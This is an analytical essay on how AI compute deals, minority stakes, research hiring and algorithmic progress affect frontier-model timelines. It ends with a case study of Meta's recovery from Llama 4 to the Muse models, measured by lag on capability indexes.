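In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, granted OpenAI a warrant, giving it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys and installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with the first gigawatt. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600.

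The warrant works as a discount that grows with AMD's share price. If OpenAI earned every share and the price were $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt installed. But OpenAI gets nothing when it signs, so it has to finance the first chips some other way. The warrant could still help OpenAI get compute sooner by giving it a second source of chips when Nvidia's are scarce, if its engineers can adapt their software to AMD's hardware quickly.

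### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025 had this form. Microsoft planned to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to a CNBC story that Newsio republished. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Even if both companies invested the maximum, Anthropic would have to find at least half of the $30 billion elsewhere.

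In a hypothetical deal, a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The cash returns to the chip maker, which has in effect exchanged chips that cost $3 billion to make for shares priced at $10 billion. It also reports $10 billion of sales. The deal is more than an accounting trick because the developer gets chips it can train on.

How much time the developer gains depends on when it could have raised the money elsewhere. If other investors would have supplied the $10 billion three months later, the deal brings those chips forward by at most three months. If they would have supplied it on the same day, the deal changes who owns the shares but does not speed up the next model. The gain is probably small for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised large sums from many investors. A less established cloud company, which pays more to borrow,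 may gain more.

If the chip maker has already sold everything it can produce, the developer's extra chips would otherwise have gone to another customer. The world's total computing capacity rises only if the deal leads to more chip production, or if it pays for buildings and power without which finished chips would sit in storage.

Circular financing also makes demand harder to judge. A chip maker's sales to a customer it has financed don't show that anyone outside the arrangement wants to pay for AI. If the customer's revenue disappoints, the chip maker can lose sales while its stake in the customer loses value. Developers that expected more money from the chip maker would then have to cut back, so a forecast that relies on several linked deals should allow for them failing together.

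### Cloud companies' stakes in developers

Amazon and Google own minority stakes in Anthropic, which trains frontier models rather than supplying data or infrastructure to the companies that do. Amazon had committed $8 billion by November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division its main training partner. In April 2026 Amazon said it would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Google announced a $10 billion investment that month, with up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain targets.

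Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic can speed up the development of its models by paying for compute. They do much less for Amazon's and Google's own models, except through what the two companies learn from supplying chips to a demanding customer. Google's stake may even help a competitor to its Gemini models. When a cloud company invests in a developer, forecasters should usually update their forecast for the developer first.

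*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had received equity and, depending on the deal, rights to part of the developer's revenue, to consultation or some control over decisions, and to a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services, so some of the money returned to the investors.

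The staff also found that a partner could obtain sensitive technical and business information that other companies couldn't get. They worried that the partnerships might make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and for other start-ups to get compute and engineers, but they did not conclude that the deals were illegal. For forecasters, it matters that two stakes of the same size can carry very different rights. The Information reported, for example, that Meta acquired small holdings in AI companies including SSI and Perplexity, but no right to their information, when it bought into the venture fund of two investors it was recruiting.

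### Why buyers stop short of a full purchase

A minority stake can be much quicker than a merger. US law requires companies to notify the authorities before completing a large purchase of voting shares, and an in-depth review can last a year or more. Purchases of non-voting shares are exempt. Meta had another reason to avoid a review in June 2025, because the FTC was suing it over its earlier purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta finalised the Scale deal within days of the news breaking around 10 June. If Wang had had to wait for a year-long merger review, he would have arrived too late to influence the models that Meta released in the first half of 2026.

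Buying a minority stake still carries legal risk because the authorities can challenge the purchase if it harms competition, as Axios noted when Meta completed the deal. The FTC's study of cloud partnerships shows that officials consider the rights that come with the shares as well as the percentage bought.

Buyers also have commercial reasons to take only a minority stake. A supplier that stays independent can keep its other customers, whose revenue supports the value of the stake. Meta's experience with Scale suggests that a 49 per cent stake, even without voting rights, was too large for this to work well. A partial purchase also leaves the supplier responsible for its own contracts, staff and legal problems, and it can reward shareholders whose founder is leaving. Scale said its investors and employees would share in the proceeds of Meta's payment, and by November 2025 the company had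 about $1 billion in hand.

### Questions for judging a stake

The answers to these questions should show whether a stake is likely to speed up the buyer's models.

1. Who is moving to the buyer? If a founder or research team moves and the supply terms stay much the same, the deal is mainly a hire. The size of the investment then says little about how much research the newcomers will add.

2. What is the next model waiting for? A stake in a data firm can help a developer that is short of expert data for post-training. It won't help one whose pretraining recipe has failed.

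3. What does the buyer get that it couldn't have got by contract? Good evidence would be a reserved share of output, an earlier delivery date or an engineering team that works only for the buyer. A promise to "deepen" a partnership is weak evidence.

4. Where does the cash go? Money that the supplier spends on chips, power or staff can add capacity. Money that goes to its existing shareholders can't, unless they reinvest it.

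5. How much has the investor paid, and what triggers the rest? "Up to" figures and letters of intent belong in a forecast only at a discount, with each payment dated by the condition attached to it.

6. Does the buyer use the supplier more after the deal? If its researchers keep ordering from competitors, the stake probably isn't giving them better data or service.

7. Can rivals replace the supplier? If they can do so within weeks, the buyer gains little by driving them away, and the supplier loses revenue that the buyer partly owns.

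If the stake brings the buyer no new staff, no extra supply and no earlier delivery, it is purely a financial investment and should not change when the buyer's next model arrives.

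## Combining researchers and compute

New researchers often have to share the chips a company already has. Suppose a team of 20 has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, and the company hires 20 more people. The team still has enough compute for only 100 experiments of the same size. The new researchers can help choose better experiments, or design smaller ones that answer the same question, so the team probably learns more each month, but it is unlikely to learn twice as much.

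Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that relates the inputs of an activity to its output. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) built one for AI research and tried to estimate it from the records of four developers. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but the formula applies equally to human researchers.

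### The production function

The first equation gives the speed at which a developer's algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, which a second equation builds from compute and labour:

F = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- θ is a constant that sets the scale.
- φ measures how past progress affects new progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain in efficiency takes more effort than the last.
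- K is research compute and L is research labour.
- γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − γ for labour.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other.
- λ is the penalty for parallel work and is at most 1. The simpler formula for hiring applied it to labour alone. Here it applies to effort as a whole, because teams can duplicate experiments as well as ideas.

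At an elasticity of 0, the scarcer input sets the limit, so extra researchers add nothing without extra chips. At 1, the second equation reduces to K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the Cobb–Douglas form. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. "Constant elasticity" means σ stays the same for any mix of researchers and chips.

### What extra researchers add when compute is fixed

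The table gives compute and labour equal weight (γ = 0.5) and sets both to 1 before the hiring. Compute then stays at 1 while the number of researchers doubles or rises tenfold. The progress columns take the square root of effort (a parallel-work exponent of 0.5).

| Elasticity σ | Effort, 2× researchers | Progress, 2× researchers | Effort, 10× researchers | Progress, 10× researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
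| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 3.2 | 1.78 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 1.21 | 4.6 | 2.15 |
| Any, if compute rises by the same factor | 2 | 1.41 | 10 | 3.16 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), so doubling the researchers raises effort to 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or 1.33. Hiring more researchers can never raise effort above 2, because the compute term stays at 0.5. This limit disappears at an elasticity of 1 or more.

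For a hiring drive of ordinary size, the elasticity hardly matters. The 60 hires in the earlier example raised research labour by 5.9 per cent. With equal weights on labour and compute, that raises effort by 2.9 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, 1 or 2.58, and by 2.5 per cent even at 0.1. With λ at 0.7, as in that example, progress speeds up by 2.0 per cent, and the new hires' extra work saves one week in a year. The earlier figures were 4.1 per cent and two weeks because that calculation in effect gave labour all the weight.

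The elasticity matters more when a company buys chips while hiring. If it also doubles its research compute, the same hires add 3.9 per cent to effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but 2.3 per cent at 2.58. A forecaster who estimates the gains from hiring and compute separately and multiplies them will therefore slightly underestimate the combined gain if people and chips are complements, and slightly overestimate it if they are substitutes.

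### How easily people and chips replace each other

No developer has published an experiment that varied one input and held the other fixed, so Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies bought as prices changed. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Assuming that each company chose the cheapest mix for the research it wanted to do, the production function implies a straight line:

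ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is a researcher's pay and r is the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity, so a value of 2.58 means that when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2.58 per cent more compute per researcher. This estimate comes from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

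The second version of the model allows for the growth of frontier models. A test that was large enough to be informative in 2016 might reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with E, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute a company uses to train its models, and x is how many times smaller a run can be and still reliably predict the full-size result. If a run a thousandth of the full size is enough, x is 1,000. With E as the input, the estimated elasticity is about −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, a company can't make up for missing experiments at all by adding researchers.

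An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can produce both answers. Suppose pay stays the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a company quadruples its staff and uses 400 times as much compute for both research and training. Compute per researcher rises 100-fold in response to a tenfold price change, which gives an elasticity of 2. But a near-frontier experiment also takes 400 times as much compute, so it costs 40 times as much even at the lower price. The company runs the same number of experiments as before, with four times the staff. Experiments per researcher therefore fall fourfold in response to a 40-fold price rise, which gives an elasticity of about 0.4.

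Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

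They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the raw-compute version is less stable than that suggests. When they calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity fell to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute slight complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with an elasticity below 1.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to final training runs, which leaves nine times as much for everything else. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would move the line up or down without changing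 its slope, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both estimates. Assuming a fixed ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year.

The labour figures are rough too. The headcounts include all staff, which skews the estimates unless researchers' share of the workforce stayed constant. They also count a new graduate the same as the inventor of a major training method. The pay data come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

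Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the calculation changed the slope, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right. This test is weaker than it looks because they had calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable was bound to explain much of the result.

Experiments on algorithms give some independent support to the near-frontier version. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, and found that much of the gap depends on the scale of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example from their work. The Transformer, the design behind today's language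 models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient in runs of 3×10¹⁶.

A team that tests only in tiny runs could discard an idea that would help at full size, but comparing runs of several small sizes may show that the idea's advantage grows with size. The Olmo team chose its recipe with smaller models, so small experiments do help. The true elasticity probably lies between the two estimates. I would not use a value above 1 in a forecast without evidence that the company can test its ideas with little compute.

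### How much weight labour deserves

For hires on the usual scale, labour's weight in the formula matters more than the elasticity. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) put this weight at 0.8, leaving 0.2 for compute. They used the Cobb–Douglas form, in which labour's weight equals the share of output a company spends on labour if it pays each input what it contributes. They therefore used payroll's share of output at American research and development organisations as their estimate.

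These weights fit some long-run trends. Computing power doubles about every two years, while AI papers and patents double about every ten, the rate that a weight of 0.2 on compute would produce if little else changed. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks rose faster, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this may be because AI's share of all computing grew, whereas their calculation holds it constant.

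A weight of 0.8 on labour is probably too high for a frontier developer, which spends far more on chips relative to staff than an ordinary research organisation does. Cunningham and colleagues also infer an input's weight from its share of spending, but cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. In the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, staff cost roughly a third as much as R&D compute, which also suggests a lower weight. Tadepalli uses an equation by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an intermediate weight, with exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on R&D compute.

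The table applies each weight to the 60 hires, with an elasticity of 1 and λ at 0.7.

| Labour's weight | Origin | Effort after doubling researchers | Time saved by the hires' extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier hiring example | 2 | 14 days |
| 0.8 | Douglas and Verstyuk | 1.74 | 12 days |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's equation | 1.46 | 8 days |
| 0.5 | Equal weights | 1.41 | 7 days |
| 0.33 | Share of training costs | 1.26 | 5 days |

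Spending shares are a fair guide to how much researchers and compute each matter only if companies buy the right mix of the two. A company that is short of chips because its data centre is late has spent less on compute than it wanted to, so its accounts understate how much compute matters. A company that has overpaid for staff will appear to depend on labour more than it does.

### Which data would settle it

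Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on substitution between researchers and compute inconclusive. Better data alone might not settle the question, because nobody has established whether larger frontier models require larger experiments. More is known about how fast the inputs grow. They cite estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They found no data on how much compute developers use to run AI systems that help with research.

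The most direct test would be for a developer to give its teams random amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The three answers would be enough to work out the main unknowns. If doubling both inputs would multiply progress by 1.41, λ is 0.5. If doubling either one alone would multiply it by 1.15, the weights are equal and the elasticity is about 0.5. But at an elasticity of 2.58, doubling either one alone would multiply progress by 1.21, and few managers could tell that from 1.15. A question about ten times as many researchers would work better, since the answer would be 1.35 at the lower elasticity and 2.15 at the higher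 one.

Developers could also publish staff numbers by seniority, separate researchers from engineers, and report spending on experiments over time. Anthropic has released a first snapshot of how it allocates compute, and says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. Several years of data could show how a company responds when prices or staffing change, which a single snapshot can't, and could replace the fixed ratio that weakens the current estimates.

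The parallel-work exponent, λ, may not be constant either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an essay in which Phil Trammell argues that models of AI research leave out the technology for dividing work among many researchers. If better tools reduce duplication, λ will rise and large teams will become more productive.

### How fast algorithms improve

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point the same day, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

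Outsiders' estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match a level some model has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

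The last column of the table shows how much time a discovery that raises efficiency by 25 per cent would save if algorithms were the only source of progress.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a 25% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data and model size (Gundlach) | 1.6× | 5.7 months |
| Training to the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.5× | 2.9 months |
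| Pretraining, 2012–2023 (cited by MIRI) | 3× | 2.4 months |
| All of training (cited by Cunningham and colleagues) | 3.5× | 2.1 months |
| All of training, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10× | 1.2 months |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 (MIRI) | 16–60× | 0.7–1.0 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time any single discovery saves, because rivals and colleagues would soon have made the same progress in other ways.

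The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. Better data can raise capability without any new algorithm, and Epoch AI considers it responsible for much of the measured progress. Growth in training compute can also inflate the figures, because some methods become more valuable in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company's new model might need 3×10²⁵ operations where its old methods would have needed 10²⁶, about a 3.3-fold gain. At the previous year's scale, the new methods might need 10²⁵ operations where the old ones needed 2.5×10²⁵, only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson expects the distortion to be small if companies compare their methods every few months.

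If public estimates of recent models' compute are too high, as Kaplan writes, outsiders may also have underestimated recent algorithmic progress. They usually calculate that progress as the part of the capability gain that extra compute can't explain, so overestimating compute makes the remainder too small.

A forecaster can avoid choosing a yearly rate by converting efficiency gains into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms act like extra compute, a 25 per cent gain in efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 1.25, or about 1.5 points. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that equals a little over five weeks of progress. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress.

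The same figures imply a limit on what a lasting increase in research effort can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which implies that a company that permanently doubles its effort eventually has twice the efficiency it would otherwise have. This gain then stops growing, because further improvements become harder to find. On that assumption, doubling effort brings a given capability forward by at most about four months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the return on research effort at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so the limit could be anywhere from about two to ten months.

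### What good researchers are worth

If algorithms account for most of the recent gains, people who can improve them work on the most valuable part of the problem. But researchers don't necessarily matter more than compute, because they need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers increased their staff and their chips together, so it's impossible to tell from their progress how much either would have achieved alone.

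Not all algorithmic progress comes from a developer's own researchers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Other companies could read about both and adopt them without hiring the inventors. A very large discovery is possible, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a typical senior hire will add within a year.

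A faster research team also speeds up only part of the work that leads to a better model. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when AI tools make engineering 1.6 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain is smaller because engineering is one part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress.

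The production function probably undervalues the best researchers, because it counts each of them as equal to several average ones. Tadepalli points out that under such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. This is implausible, because some research problems can't be solved by any number of people who lack the necessary skill. Giving a senior hire a weight of 2.4 or 10, as in the earlier example, has the same weakness.

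Good judgement can also save compute. In the near-frontier version of the model, a researcher who can learn more from small runs raises x, which represents how much can be learned from them. At a company short of compute, a 10 per cent rise in x helps as much as 10 per cent more research chips, while 10 per cent more staff might add almost nothing. Knowing which experiments failed elsewhere has a similar effect, because the company can skip them and use its chips for other work.

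Even with a fixed supply of chips, using equal weights reduces the estimated saving from the 60 hires only from about five weeks to four. Their extra work saves one week instead of two, but the knowledge they bring still saves three. Three-quarters of the total now depends on what a few of the hires know.

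## Meta from 2025 to 2026

In July 2024 Meta was very close to the frontier. Its largest Llama 3.1 model, which anyone could download, scored 129.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one point below the best model then available, according to Epoch AI's data from September 2026. Nine months later Meta released its next generation of models, which scored almost 12 points below the frontier. Meta then began its hiring drive, bought its stake in Scale and greatly increased its data-centre budget.

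### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. It also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that it had used to teach Maverick and was still training on about 32,000 chips. Neither released model was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had released its first reasoning models seven months earlier and DeepSeek had published a method for building them in January.

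The launch also damaged trust in Meta's test results. Meta had entered a conversational version of Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That version ranked second, while the version Meta released ranked far lower. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He said Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

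Meta was delaying Behemoth at the same time. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that the company had moved the release from April to June, and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released the model. It had already used tens of thousands of chips to train Behemoth, so a shortage of compute is an unlikely reason.

### A new laboratory

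Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang described what came next in *Muse Wonder*, an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) for the launch of the model of that name. Witman reports that Zuckerberg began asking people for advice after Llama 4's lukewarm reception. Two days after a 44-minute call with Zuckerberg, Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was that a company doesn't need many people, only very good ones, and its second was to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg said that the company disliked the direction Llama 4 was taking and that he was ready to put together a new team.

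On 30 June 2025, after the Scale deal, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. His memo named 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and another recruit had led reasoning work for Google's Gemini 2.5. Meta had no reasoning model of its own. In July, Shengjia Zhao, one of the OpenAI recruits, became the lab's chief scientist.

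Reports of Meta's offers to these people are unreliable, as with the disputed $100 million signing bonuses. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. A Meta spokesperson called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch declined at first, then joined Meta in October 2025.

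Meta reorganised the laboratory several times in its first months. In August 2025 it split its AI staff into four groups and paused hiring, after recruiting more than 50 researchers and engineers. It described the pause as ordinary organisational planning. At least two recruits had already returned to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs but spared TBD Lab, the group of mostly new hires building the next flagship model. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. In November LeCun, who had founded Meta's long-term research laboratory in 2013, announced he would leave to start his own company.

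These changes make Meta's headcount a poor guide to its research effort. As planned, the company was adding people at the top and removing many more below them. The earlier hiring example, in which 60 newcomers join a working team of 400, doesn't fit a company that replaces the people in charge and throws out their recipe.

### From Avocado to Muse Spark

Meta called the new flagship Avocado internally. According to CNBC, some people at Meta had expected it before the end of 2025, but by December the target was the first quarter of 2026. In March *The New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed it to at least May. In internal tests Avocado had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3, which was four months old.

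Meta released the model on 8 April as Muse Spark, about a month before the earliest date in that report. Its ECI score fits the leaked test results well. In Epoch AI's September data, the best version of Gemini 2.5 scores 145.8, Muse Spark 152.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.1. Meta may have improved the model in the last weeks before release, but it probably also decided to release a model that was still behind. It described Muse Spark as small and fast by design, with larger models to follow.

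Outside tests confirmed a large improvement. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18. Muse Spark ranked in the top five, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It was weaker at tasks that resemble office work, scoring 1,427 to GPT-5.4's 1,676.

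In the results from Artificial Analysis (2026), Muse Spark did well on hard academic questions and physics research problems. It scored 39.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 44.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.6 for GPT-5.4. On the physics problems it scored 11 per cent, the fifth-highest result. It also produced fewer tokens during the tests than some of its competitors. Techpoint Africa, a news site, reports that it produced 58 million, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 160 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

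Meta was more careful with its comparisons than it had been with Llama 4. *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains that Meta gave each rival model the better of its published score and Meta's own measurement. Meta also ran the rivals at their highest reasoning settings. These choices make it less likely that the improvement came from test conditions that favoured Meta's model, although they don't rule out training aimed at the benchmarks.

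Meta then updated the model quickly, releasing Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the July model a score of 51, eight points above the original, with the gains concentrated in scientific reasoning, coding and knowledge. OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* reports a score of 54 for the August model, which tied Meta with SpaceXAI for third place among American developers.

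### Muse Wonder and the money behind it

On 12 October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the result of a 14-month overhaul of its AI work, which dates the start to August 2025. Both are aimed at agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks for a user. Meta trained them on long-running jobs so that they would keep making progress when one approach failed. Meta used to let anyone download its models, but it did not do so with these. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that developers can use the standard version through Meta's paid interface at $4 per million input tokens, but that the Full version is only for subscribers to Meta's coding product.

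Meta trained the two models at Prometheus, its data centre in Ohio, which draws about a gigawatt. Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Prometheus would open in 2026, and Meta released a model trained there about 15 months after the announcement.

Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. Techpoint Africa reports that at the start of 2026 Meta projected $115 billion to $135 billion for the year. By October it expected $130 billion to $145 billion, according to Witman. The midpoint of the later range is 1.9 times the 2025 figure and almost ten times what Meta paid for its stake in Scale. These totals cover the whole company, not only the AI laboratory.

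Zuckerberg and Wang describe the decision behind the increase as a gamble. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that in late 2025 he was discussing a commitment of "$100 billion, $200 billion", an offhand figure, and that "we haven't seen the models yet." Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took him aside several times at a meeting in Hawaii to say that the model had to work because failure would be very bad for the company's finances. A forecaster would therefore have been wrong to infer from the size of the budget that Meta already knew its research was going well.

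Little of Meta's 2026 budget can have helped Muse Spark, which came out in the second week of April. If equipment spending made a difference to that model, it was mostly spending from 2025 or earlier. Muse Wonder could benefit from chips that Meta installed in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest of the 2026 budget will help models that Meta hasn't released yet, if it helps any.

### How far behind Meta was

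All the scores in the table come from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026. The last two columns give the lag by the two methods described earlier. One method divides the gap by a trend of 14 points a year, and the other counts the months since the frontier first reached the model's score.

| Model | Released | ECI score | Best available | Gap | Lag by trend | Lag by dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
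| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 | 9.9 months | 6.7 months |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 months | 4.6 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 154.3 | 162.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 months | 6.9 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 months | 5.9 months |

Between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, Meta's lag at release fell by almost half on one method and by about a third on the other. The drop looks much larger from one day to the next. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model on the index was still Maverick, about 19 months behind when measured by dates. The next day, with Muse Spark, the lag was under five months. Most of that improvement had built up inside the company over the previous year, when nobody outside could measure it.

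Meta stopped closing the gap over the summer. From April to August, its best score rose by 2.6 points, while the best score of any model rose by 3.9. On the Artificial Analysis scale, scores rose from 43 to 54 across the same three Muse Spark models. The difference between the two scales probably comes from their mix of tests, since the updates improved coding and office tasks more than general ability.

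Muse Spark's lag also depends heavily on the edition of the index. Early reports gave it a score of 154 against a best score of 158, a lag of 3.4 months by trend. In the data behind Epoch AI's study of open-weight models in spring 2026, the scores were 155.1 and 157.7, a lag of 2.2 months. By September the same two models were 5.1 months apart. The 90 per cent interval for Muse Spark's score in September runs from 150.7 to 156.6, equivalent to a lag of 1.7 to 6.7 months by trend, even if the best model's score is exact. These figures could support describing Meta's recovery as either strong or mediocre.

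Muse Wonder came out six weeks after the September edition, so it has to be judged on a different scale. In October Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder Full 56 on its Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 and three above GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be compared with Meta's 54 in August. GPT-5.5 had 55 that month, and GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, is unlikely to be two points worse. Globaia, a science-communication organisation, explains that the fifth version of the index re-scored only the newest models. The index had evidently changed before that too, because the original Muse Spark fell from 52 in April to 43 in July.

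The two indexes also rank the models differently. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at the top of the ECI with 166, while Artificial Analysis placed it below Muse Wonder Full and Sonnet 5.5. To match Astra on the ECI, Meta would have needed to gain 11 points over Muse Spark 1.2 in under ten weeks. That is possible with a much larger model, but an ordinary follower would take a year to gain that much. Muse Wonder's October ranking is consistent with an ECI lag of zero to about four months.

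Meta then fell further behind within a month, though its own model had not changed. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best ECI score by five points in November, and Hong soon rated GPT-6.2 Astra about level with it. At the usual trend, a rise of that size takes 4.3 months, so Meta's lag by that method grew from 0–4 months to 4–8 months.

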